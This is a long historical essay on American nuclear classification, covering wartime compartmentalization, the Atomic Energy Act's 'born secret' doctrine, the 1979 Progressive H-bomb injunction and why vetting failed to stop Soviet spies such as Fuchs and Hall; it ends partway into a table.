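# What the history of nuclear classification shows about the costs of keeping a technology secret

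## How did nuclear information come to be classified, and what would count as a cost?

Under nuclear classification, the United States government allows only people with permission to see certain information about nuclear weapons, the materials that go into them and the production of nuclear energy. Declassification removes that restriction. The system began as wartime rules, and Congress made it permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Eighty years of practice have left a long but incomplete record of what the secrecy protected and what it cost.

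The physics behind nuclear technology was public from the start. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, showed that neutrons, which are particles found in atomic nuclei, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. Each split releases a great deal of energy and, as experiments early in 1939 indicated, two or three new neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and the process can continue as a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction steady, while a bomb lets it multiply almost instantly. The uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction is called fissile material. It is hard to get because most natural uranium is not fissile, so a bomb-maker must either separate out the rare uranium-235 or make plutonium in a reactor. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a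 longer history of government secrecy, cites Senate testimony from November 1945 by General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, that getting the material had been the hardest task, harder than building the bomb itself.

### The wartime system

Nuclear secrecy began with civilian scientists rather than the military. In 1940, physicists held back some of their own papers on fission, and the government set up the National Defense Research Committee, led mostly by civilian scientists and administrators, to support the military with research. The committee adopted compartmentalization, dividing projects so that each worker learned only what their task required. Quist concludes that it did so to convince the Army and Navy that academics could keep a secret. The committee's secretary later wrote that the practice had probably gone too far.

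The Army took charge of the bomb programme in 1942 and ran it through a new unit, the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", and under him it spread from the laboratories to nearly everything else. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes the methods used. Officials split up the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person could see what the whole was for. They required suppliers to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and they divided orders for raw materials among several firms. At one of the plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, they gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product. When the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories needed to share results, Groves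 and the two laboratories' leaders drew up an agreement in June 1943 that listed the subjects scientists could discuss and the people who could discuss them.

To get access to information, a worker needed a clearance, which was official permission granted after a background check, and a job that required the information. The second condition is called the "need to know", and it applied regardless of rank. Badge colors showed workers' place in the hierarchy. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while the senior scientists, who generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, wore white ones.

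Groves overrode security concerns about staff when they hindered work on the bomb. In July 1943 he ordered his officers to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, although an Army investigator had reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. Groves wrote afterwards that all security decisions had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

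Outside the project, secrecy depended on cooperation. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. The request had no legal force, and the project's security staff read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines to check compliance. Congress mostly voted the money without knowing its purpose. While the sums were modest, the Army drew them from its general engineering budget. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, so the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. Four senators received the same briefing in June. Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who had not been briefed, heard rumours of waste and in February 1945 demanded to inspect the sites before he approved more funds. Stimson and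 another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit, and in May he toured the Tennessee plants with four colleagues.

Wartime secrecy worked better on the public and most of Congress, who paid for the project but knew nothing about it until Hiroshima, than on American physicists. Oppenheimer told the Senate in December 1945 that he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing. Physicists were best able to interpret the clues. They had noticed where their colleagues had gone, and the *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943, an ordinary reference work, reported that physics laboratories had used most of that year's uranium for research on "uranium isotopes as a source of energy".

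### The dispute of 1945 and 1946

When the war ended, these arrangements lost much of their legal and voluntary basis. Press censorship stopped. The Espionage Act of 1917 still bound people who had worked on the project, but whether it applied to anyone else was far from clear. In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of security. Scientists from the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories organised against it, and it never became law.

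They opposed secrecy on practical grounds as much as on principle. Wellerstein (2012) summarises their case in *A tale of openness and secrecy* with their own slogan, that there was "no secret to be kept". Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature as American ones. Secrecy might slow them a little, but it would also slow American science, because research depends on open communication. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, warned that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was free of control.

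President Truman took the opposite view in a message to Congress that October. He argued that restrictions on scientific communication might seem drastic, but the bomb "involves forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". Many legislators feared above all that the technology would reach a future enemy, and in February 1946 they learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic information. The scientists preferred a compromise, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, which would have left basic science free and restricted only the related techniques. Legislators reasonably objected that the two were hard to separate. One witness told the Senate that in his experience they "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Congress gave up trying to distinguish them. *Secrecy in Three Acts* (Galison 2010) recounts that the bill's section headed "Dissemination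 of Information" became "Control of Information" during the hearings. James Newman, who had been counsel to the Senate committee, harshly criticized the result and attributed the fear of losing the secret to superstition.

The two camps disagreed less about the facts than their slogans suggest. The scientists conceded that secrecy could gain some time, and the question was how much, and whether the gain outweighed the harm. For a committee of scientists that Groves himself appointed in November 1945, under the physicist Richard Tolman, the right amount of secrecy depended on how soon war was expected. In its report, quoted in Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, the committee wrote that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years on.

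In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the atomic bomb, set out to learn how it worked from pre-war papers and the Smyth Report, the government's history of the project, published that August. By early 1946 they had a book manuscript that included, in simplified form, the principle of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The government kept even the name of that principle secret until 1951. According to Wellerstein, Groves insisted that they cut the passage, and they agreed. The case supports the scientists' claim that competent outsiders could work out central ideas quickly. It is weaker evidence about how soon a rival could build a weapon. The group had an official history to start from, one naval officer suspected that they had picked up hints from Los Alamos veterans, and a rival that worked out the idea would still have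 to build a plant to produce plutonium.

### Secrecy by statute

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 the Army handed its laboratories and plants to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency led by five commissioners that would run weapons production and nuclear research until 1975. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses, to oversee the AEC. The scientists had won civilian control but had lost the argument over secrecy. The new law also ended the sharing of information with Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb and had expected the sharing to continue.

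The Act centred on a new legal category, Restricted Data, which covers information on nuclear weapons, fissile material and its use in producing energy until the government declassifies the information. Quist describes the Act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

Most other government secrets rest on presidential orders. A president can replace such an order, and several have. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), for instance, set up a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying national security information. Under it, a document on a new tank or a diplomatic negotiation is not classified until an authorized official decides it should be. Nuclear information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it is created, whoever creates it, without any such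 decision. Officials still have to judge whether a given fact falls within the legal definition, but they weigh the harm of releasing it only when someone proposes to declassify it. Nuclear information therefore stays secret unless someone acts to release it.

Quist gives a historical reason for the difference. Private firms developed most conventional military technology and then sold it to the government, which had to act to keep any of it secret. Almost all American nuclear knowledge after 1942 came from government projects that were already secret, so a rule that all of it starts out classified matched existing practice. The rule became harder to defend once people outside the government began doing their own nuclear work.

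### What to weigh, and why it is hard

The claimed benefit of this system is that it delays rivals, a more modest aim than permanent denial because of the kind of secret involved. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, contrasts a soldier's plan, which can stay secret indefinitely, with a fact of physics, which any competent laboratory can rediscover. The scientists whom Groves appointed to review documents for release made much the same point in August 1946, when they wrote that the "facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". Secrecy can delay a rival by months or years. The value of that delay depends on whether lack of the hidden information was holding the rival back, and on what the leading country does with the time.

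Secrecy also has several kinds of cost. Researchers may repeat each other's work or miss errors that an outsider would have caught. Legislators and voters cannot judge a programme if they do not know what it does, as Engel could not in 1945. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, makes this complaint about the whole American system. It argues that slow declassification and overclassification, the classifying of information whose release would not harm national security, leave lawmakers unable to tell whether the government's conduct is lawful or effective. Secrecy can also endanger workers or neighbours who do not learn of a hazard in time to avoid it. Finally, classification costs money. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Restricted Data* puts federal spending on it at roughly $20 billion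 a year, but that figure covers all government secrets and does not show what the nuclear ones cost.

Nobody can count what is still secret, and the known cases are not a fair sample, because they are the ones that a leak, a lawsuit or a declassification happened to bring to light. Closed files may hide both harms and successes, since a government has good reason not to announce which of its secrets a rival most needed. Even basic facts about how well the system worked can take decades to come out. The official history of the Manhattan Project runs to thirty-six volumes, and the government released the last of them only in 2014, with deletions by the Central Intelligence Agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reported that one of the volumes released late gave the number of wartime cases in which project information had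 reached unauthorised people, a figure that had taken almost seventy years to come out.

Secrecy also coincided with a state monopoly and wartime haste, and it is easy to blame secrecy for harms they caused. A fair test is whether a given harm would still have happened if the information had been open and everything else had stayed the same. The government owned nearly all the fissile material and controlled the patents. Galison describes how the company Consolidated Engineering sued after the AEC used its patented gas-analysing instrument without a licence. In January 1955 the court refused any compensation because the 1946 Act gave inventors no patent rights over the production of fissile material. The instrument was not secret, so full openness would not have prevented the company's loss. In other cases the motive for secrecy was itself bureaucratic. Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's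 deputy, recalled saying in 1950 that a Manhattan Project needed a degree of secrecy "essential to avoid interference" with its command.

That test requires a comparison with events that never happened. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Groves maintained that it had made the work more efficient by keeping scientists from straying into questions outside their own work. Both had been there, but neither could observe how the project would have gone without compartmentalization. Only partial comparisons are possible, between countries or between a field before and after declassification, and these have their own flaws. Szilard made one such comparison. British scientists, who worked without compartments, told Washington in mid-1941 that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible, and Szilard thought the Americans should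 have reached that conclusion the year before. But Britain was already at war in 1941 and the United States was not, so the British had a reason unrelated to compartmentalization to pursue the question.

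## What does it mean for information to be "born secret"?

The "born secret" doctrine comes from the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, though the phrase itself does not appear in the Act. Quist points out that the Act does not even describe nuclear information as "classified"; it only implies this by providing for declassification. Congress first defined Restricted Data in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* and kept the definition, with small changes, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 Act and is still in force.

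### The definition, clause by clause

| Clause | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "all data concerning" | "all data concerning" |
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Material | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | "use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
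| Exception | data the AEC decides it can publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | data the AEC has declassified or moved to another category |

The phrase "all data" sets no limit by author, owner or origin. The category therefore includes a calculation that a hobbyist does at home as well as a blueprint from Los Alamos. Read literally, it also includes the output of a computer program. It seems to cover foreign discoveries too. Quist infers this from a clause of the 1954 Act that lets the AEC and the head of the CIA remove information about other countries' nuclear programmes from the category, which would make no sense unless that information was already in it.

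The three subjects changed little between the Acts. In 1954 Congress added "design" to the weapons clause and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. The energy clause covers reactors as well as bombs, so the technical information a future civilian industry would need was secret from the start. By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and it added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to the reasons for sharing information. Quist credits those additions with much of the declassification that followed.

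The only exception to "all data" is data that the government has released or moved to another category. Facts that someone has already printed or that a foreign laboratory has found independently are not exempt. The born-secret doctrine follows from combining "all data" with this single exception. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for a government contractor, remarked that the words "born classified" give "the professional classificationist unanswerable authority".

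### What happens to a private author

Suppose an engineer with no clearance and no government contract reads library books and works out how part of a weapon operates. If the government has never declassified that fact, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, even though no official has seen them and she may have no way of knowing their status. The Act does not forbid her to do the work, but Quist observes that someone in her position might have no right to keep her own notes, because she has no clearance.

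She risks prosecution if she passes the information on. The main federal offence, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who holds Restricted Data "lawfully or unlawfully" and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to any person, even in a private letter to a friend. It also covers attempts and conspiracies to do so.

The offence also requires one of two states of mind. If she intends to injure the United States or to give an advantage to any foreign nation, the maximum sentence is life in prison. The 1946 Act also allowed the death penalty for intent to injure the United States, if a jury recommended it, but Congress abolished that in 1969. If she only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do either, the maximum is ten years and a $50,000 fine. If she has no reason to expect either injury or advantage, she does not commit this offence, although the data remain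 restricted. On its face, "any foreign nation" includes allies.

Officials, soldiers, contractors and licensed companies face a stricter rule. Under a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, they commit an offence if they pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. According to the U.S. Code, prosecutors originally needed the express direction of the Attorney General to prosecute the main offences, but Congress removed this check on overuse in 1990.

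Another section of the U.S. Code lets the government act before a disclosure. When the responsible agency judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding it. The statute still calls that agency "the Commission", but the AEC's powers over nuclear information passed to a short-lived successor in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint, meaning that it blocks publication instead of punishing the author afterwards.

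A private author can lawfully publish Restricted Data only if the government declassifies it. The 1946 test was strict, requiring that publication not adversely affect security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would pose "undue risk", which lets officials accept some danger in return for some benefit. The section of the U.S. Code on declassification requires officials to review Restricted Data continuously, but it sets no deadline for a decision and gives the author no right of appeal.

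The 1954 Act allows the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense to move data that relate mainly to the military use of weapons, such as where warheads are stored, out of Restricted Data and into a class now called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this information is still secret. Military personnel can see it with an ordinary military clearance instead of the special one that Restricted Data requires. Publishing it requires both departments to agree that the risk is not "unreasonable", and if they disagree, the President decides. Congress later allowed the departments to move weapon-design information back into Restricted Data.

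### Requests, and a student's bomb design

For three decades the government enforced its claim over private information mostly by asking people to comply. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did.

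In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. By his own account he was a below-average physics student, and he wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. There is little evidence that the government formally classified his paper, as retellings often claim. The claim usually comes without a date or the name of an official, and Quist does not include Phillips in his list of disputes over privately produced Restricted Data. The paper may well have contained Restricted Data, but the Act would not have required a decision to classify it, because any design information the government had not declassified was already restricted.

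### The Progressive case

The government's one serious attempt to enforce the doctrine in court was against *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland (2005) later described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist, "for practical as well as moral reasons". He had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and had no security clearance. Over six months he read published articles and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees, usually after telling them what he was doing. Someone may have revealed classified information to him, deliberately or not. The department classified some questions about plutonium production that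 a congressman, Ronald Dellums, had submitted on his behalf.

Morland's article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", described how a hydrogen bomb works. Day sent it to the department on 27 February 1979 and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily blocked publication the next day and held a full hearing on 26 March.

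The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information. The government disputed this. According to Warren's (1979) summary in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, it also argued that even public facts could become secret "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", if the combination threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Bethe supported the government, swearing in a statement that the manuscript's design was not in the public literature. One of the magazine's experts, the physicist Theodore Postol, had drawn on Bethe's 1950 article, which the AEC had censored.

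Warren accepted the government's case. He concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. Some of the separate facts were available, but Morland needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and ask the right questions. Warren compared him to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

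Judge Robert Warren did not think The Progressive's article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many experts. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the weapon, which suggested to him that the idea was harder to discover than the magazine claimed. He also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

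Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This reasoning is weak because it depends heavily on how bad the harm would be and hardly at all on how likely it was. The government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting the weapon, or getting it sooner. Warren also relied on written statements alone, without cross-examination, and rejected a proposal for an independent panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions.

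Warren was still uneasy, and said he knew of no earlier order of this kind against a publication in American history. Before issuing the injunction, he offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, to work out which passages to cut. The New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) that the magazine's lawyer rejected the offer because the editors considered their First Amendment rights non-negotiable.

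### How suppression can confirm a secret

A guess in a magazine is much less useful to a foreign weapons designer than a confirmed fact, because the designer cannot tell which guesses are right. Warren noted that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb. When the government went to court over one of them, it showed every reader which one to take seriously.

Scientists at the government's Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, made this complaint in a letter to Senator John Glenn in April 1979. They wrote that the government's own statements in the case had effectively admitted that Morland's design was substantially right, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, defied a court order and printed it in June.

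The editors had to keep quiet while others speculated. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio in June 1979 that he could not discuss the article's contents, or confirm or deny what anyone else had published, because that might give a clue. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to search public libraries and had published what he found.

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, citing the *Sentinel*'s articles and strong new evidence. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a weapons laboratory report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it and another report had been available for years after being declassified by mistake. The government conceded that one of the two contained all the ideas it was trying to protect. Warren still refused in a second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979). He held that an accidental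 release did not put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign agent had read them. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculation, quoting an appeals court's view that readers trust official disclosures far more than a reporter's guesses. This distinction is sound, but it counts against the lawsuit, which had itself supplied official confirmation. His opinion, as printed in the law reports, even names the disputed ideas and identifies the one he thought most needed protection.

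Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy about how much he had worked out from public sources, including a design of his own, and sent copies to newspapers. The department classified the letter and obtained a court order against *The Daily Californian*, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September. The government then abandoned its cases as pointless. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Morland's article came out in the November issue, after a court order had blocked it for more than six months. In 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute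 anyone over the affair.

When officials object to a correct guess that has appeared in print, they confirm it. Saying nothing lets the guess circulate, though wrong guesses may hide it. If few people have noticed the guess, silence may well protect the secret better.

### The unsettled constitutional question

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and American courts presume that a prior restraint violates it. The presumption is strong but not absolute. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would have required "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm to justify stopping publication.

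Warren thought the hydrogen bomb met that standard. The Pentagon Papers were history, he reasoned, and their release threatened the government with little more than embarrassment, while Morland's article concerned a weapon in current use. A statute also expressly authorised injunctions to protect Restricted Data, and no such statute had applied in the Pentagon Papers case. On appeal, the government went further and argued that the First Amendment did not protect technical data.

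The magazine replied that the country was not at war and that the harm was conjecture. A troopship's sailing date can lead to an attack within days, while a description of a bomb leads to a weapon only if another government decides to build one, finds the fissile material and spends years on the work. The magazine's lawyers also argued that the Act did not authorise prior restraint, and that it was unconstitutional if it did. They cited an earlier ruling that the Espionage Act did not cover information already in the public domain. The born-secret rule is especially open to that objection because its definition makes no exception for information that is already public.

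Even Warren's ruling supports the doctrine only in part. He held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to the magazine. But he also found that publication would cause harm grave enough to justify an injunction without the Act. So he never had to decide the most doubtful part of the doctrine, which is whether the government may suppress privately produced information merely because it falls within the Act's definition.

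No higher court has decided the question either. The magazine's lawyers had given up their right to a fast appeal, so Hansen's letter was published before an appeals court could rule. The government then had nothing left to protect, and American courts rule only on live disputes. Much of the press was relieved, because it had feared that the Supreme Court would side with the government and weaken press freedom generally. Warren's opinion came from a trial court, so other judges may cite it but do not have to follow it. It is therefore a precedent only in a loose sense, though an encyclopedia entry by Parker (2009), *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, describes it as a continuing precedent for classification cases.

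The government has made another court test less likely by using its power sparingly. In 2002, Quist knew of no other lawsuit against a private party that refused to keep Restricted Data secret. Department of Energy rules issued in 1998 required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treated privately produced information as Restricted Data. This requirement fits awkwardly with the Act because, as Quist explains, officials can recognise that information is already Restricted Data and can declassify it, but they cannot make it Restricted Data. In practice, though, the rule gave private authors something close to the individual decision that other government secrets require.

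The Secretary first used the procedure on 26 June 2001, for information about SILEX, an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers. The department had generally left research on new enrichment methods open until a method showed "reasonable potential" to produce useful quantities of material. If officials applied that threshold to SILEX, competitors could infer from their decision that the process was promising.

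## Why did the tightest secrecy of the war fail to stop the spies?

Rules about publication do little to stop someone with lawful access to a secret from handing it over in private. During the war, at least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union, then an ally, as did several others elsewhere in the Manhattan Project. Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos, but Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that they caught no spies there.

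### What each spy gave

Klaus Fuchs, the spy who passed on the most information, was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb programme and moved to the United States with a British delegation in late 1943. In New York he worked on a method of separating uranium-235, and at Los Alamos he joined the theoretical division. According to *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (Carr, 2020), he knew as much as anyone about the plutonium bomb because he had played a major part in developing it. Carr, the senior historian at Los Alamos, considers him by far the most damaging spy there.

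Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at 18, also worked on the plutonium bomb. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave in New York, he sought out Soviet intelligence officers and offered to help them. The Soviet Union therefore received the design twice, and copied it for its first test in 1949. According to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the second copy mattered because Soviet officials feared that the Americans might be giving them false information, and the leaders of their bomb project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

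David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made models of parts for the same bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an electrical engineer in New York, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass could describe what he had machined but could not explain the whole design as Fuchs could. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), Haynes, a historian, argues that Greenglass was still useful because Soviet intelligence could check the reports of a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist against one another. In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) nonetheless rate Hall as a far more valuable source than Greenglass.

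Rosenberg never worked on the bomb. He ran a large ring that stole mainly industrial and military technology, and he recruited Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and passed on plans for them. Rosenberg was a serious spy, but what he and Greenglass supplied about the bomb itself was minor compared with what Fuchs and Hall gave.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, supplied data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235, far too little for a weapon. Two soldiers in the Army's Special Engineering Detachment, which provided the project with technically trained men, went undetected much longer. One of them, George Koval, was born in the United States and moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in the early 1930s. He took an engineering degree in Moscow and came back as an agent of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He worked on radiation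 safety at Oak Ridge and then in Ohio. Historians know little about what he sent, because few GRU records have become public.

The other soldier, Oscar Seborer, worked on electrical equipment for the plutonium bomb. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified him from a few dozen pages scattered through FBI files. The evidence conflicts on how important he was. His go-between told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a Soviet message of 1947 described his group as hardly used. Carr favors the lower estimate because laboratory records show that Seborer saw only a limited part of the project.

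### Why vetting and compartments did not stop them

All of them had communist beliefs or connections, and in the most important case, that of Klaus Fuchs, officials knew it. MI5, the British security service, had concerns about Fuchs, but he was cleared after Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had hired him, vouched for him. Kassimeris and Price (2023) write in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* that Britain cleared a significant number of left-wing scientists whom it would have turned away in peacetime, because winning the war came first. Groves had made the same choice about Oppenheimer. *Catching Fuchs*, History Today's review of a biography by the physicist Frank Close, reports Close's view that MI5 should have caught Fuchs earlier, but adds that MI5 thought its information too thin to justify banning him.

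The Americans checked Hall, Greenglass and Koval mainly for skill. Hall's professors at Harvard recommended him. The Army assigned Greenglass to Los Alamos because it needed machinists, and Koval to the project because he did well on technical tests. Koval had left his Moscow degree off his forms, but neither he nor Greenglass had schemed to get his assignment. Screening did work against Rosenberg, who had lost a job on military electronics after the Army identified him as a Communist Party member. He could not safely visit New Mexico, so he sent Ruth Greenglass, whose trips to see her husband looked innocent.

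Compartmentalization limited what some of these people could give away. Seborer and Greenglass knew little beyond their own pieces of the work. But somebody had to understand how the pieces of the bomb fit together, and Fuchs was one of those people. He had also moved from uranium separation to bomb design, so he knew about both. Compartmentalization gave the least protection against the people who could do the most harm, and restricting their knowledge further would have interfered with their work.

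The FBI and the Army did catch people who approached known Soviet officials or communist organisers. FBI agents following a GRU officer saw him meet Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory. The Army called up Hiskey's reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada. An FBI microphone in the house of Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser in California, picked up Joseph Weinberg, a Berkeley physicist, offering information, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. The chemist Martin Kamen also lost his place after having lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a diplomat, although he said they had discussed only nuclear medicine.

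Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass avoided this kind of surveillance because they met American couriers. Harry Gold, an unremarkable-looking chemist from Philadelphia, collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall's college roommate made the first trip to collect from him. Soldiers at Los Alamos could get weekend passes, and Gold met Greenglass at the apartment Greenglass's wife rented in Albuquerque.

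According to Haynes, American counterintelligence also ranked the Soviet Union only fourth among its targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. For much of the war, the Army did not tell the FBI what it was protecting. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a history published by the National Security Agency and the CIA, reports an allegation that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, first learned of the Manhattan Project in 1943 from the surveillance of Nelson. The Army and the FBI separately followed Kamen to his lunch, and their teams met at the restaurant door.

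### Did Groves care more about Congress than about spies?

Another explanation, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, is that the project's leaders "prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over preventing espionage". The essay draws on Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. Groves feared that Congress would cut off his funding if it learned how much he was spending, or put him through damaging investigations after the war. He later told a congressional hearing that his security system was meant chiefly to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal staff.

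Groves's fear of Congress was real, as the wartime handling of Representative Engel shows, but it is much less certain that this fear helped the spies. The essay's summary states flatly that it did, while its main text presents this only as a possibility. Groves's testimony contrasts leaks with disloyalty, and leaks could have reached Germany as well as Congress. The testimony was also convenient for him after the spies were discovered, because it implied that his system had done the job he set it. Keeping Congress away took a few briefings and an accounting device, which could hardly have used up the investigators needed to catch Fuchs. The Army also acted when it had evidence of a Soviet contact.

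The need for speed and the fear of a German bomb explain the failure to stop the spies better than secrecy within the government does. They are why Fuchs and Oppenheimer were given clearances and why countering Soviet espionage was a low priority. Secrecy within the government also did damage, but the clearest example is the Army's silence towards the FBI, a rival agency, rather than towards Congress.

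### How codebreakers found Fuchs

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence against Nunn May, the first of the spies to be exposed. Nunn May confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year sentence. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 but found nothing; he had temporarily broken off contact with Soviet intelligence.

A codebreaking project later named Venona finally identified him. Colonel Carter Clarke of Army intelligence had started it in February 1943 to find out whether Stalin was negotiating a separate peace with Germany. Soviet clerks turned the words of a telegram into numbers from a codebook, then added random digits from a page of a "one-time pad". Nobody can break such a message if each page is used for only one message. But for a few months in early 1942, Soviet printers duplicated more than 35,000 pages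 and bound the copies into different pads. Analysts who found two messages that shared a page could begin to remove the added digits and reconstruct the codebook.

Late in 1946 Meredith Gardner, an Army linguist, read a telegram from 1944 that listed Manhattan Project scientists. In 1949 the FBI identified a source with the cover names REST and CHARLES as Fuchs, who had written a paper that one telegram quoted. By then he held a senior post at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. An MI5 interrogator told him the service was certain of his guilt, without saying how it knew, and let him believe he might keep his job if he confessed. He confessed in January 1950, and in March a British court sentenced him to 14 years.

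The FBI was able to get from Fuchs to Greenglass and Rosenberg because Soviet intelligence had broken its own rule of compartmentalization. It had told Gold, who was already going to New Mexico to see Fuchs, to visit Greenglass as well. Fuchs's description of his courier led the FBI to Gold, Gold led it to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. Hall had used other couriers, so none of these confessions implicated him.

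| Spy | How investigators identified him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn May | Defector, 1945 | Ten-year sentence |
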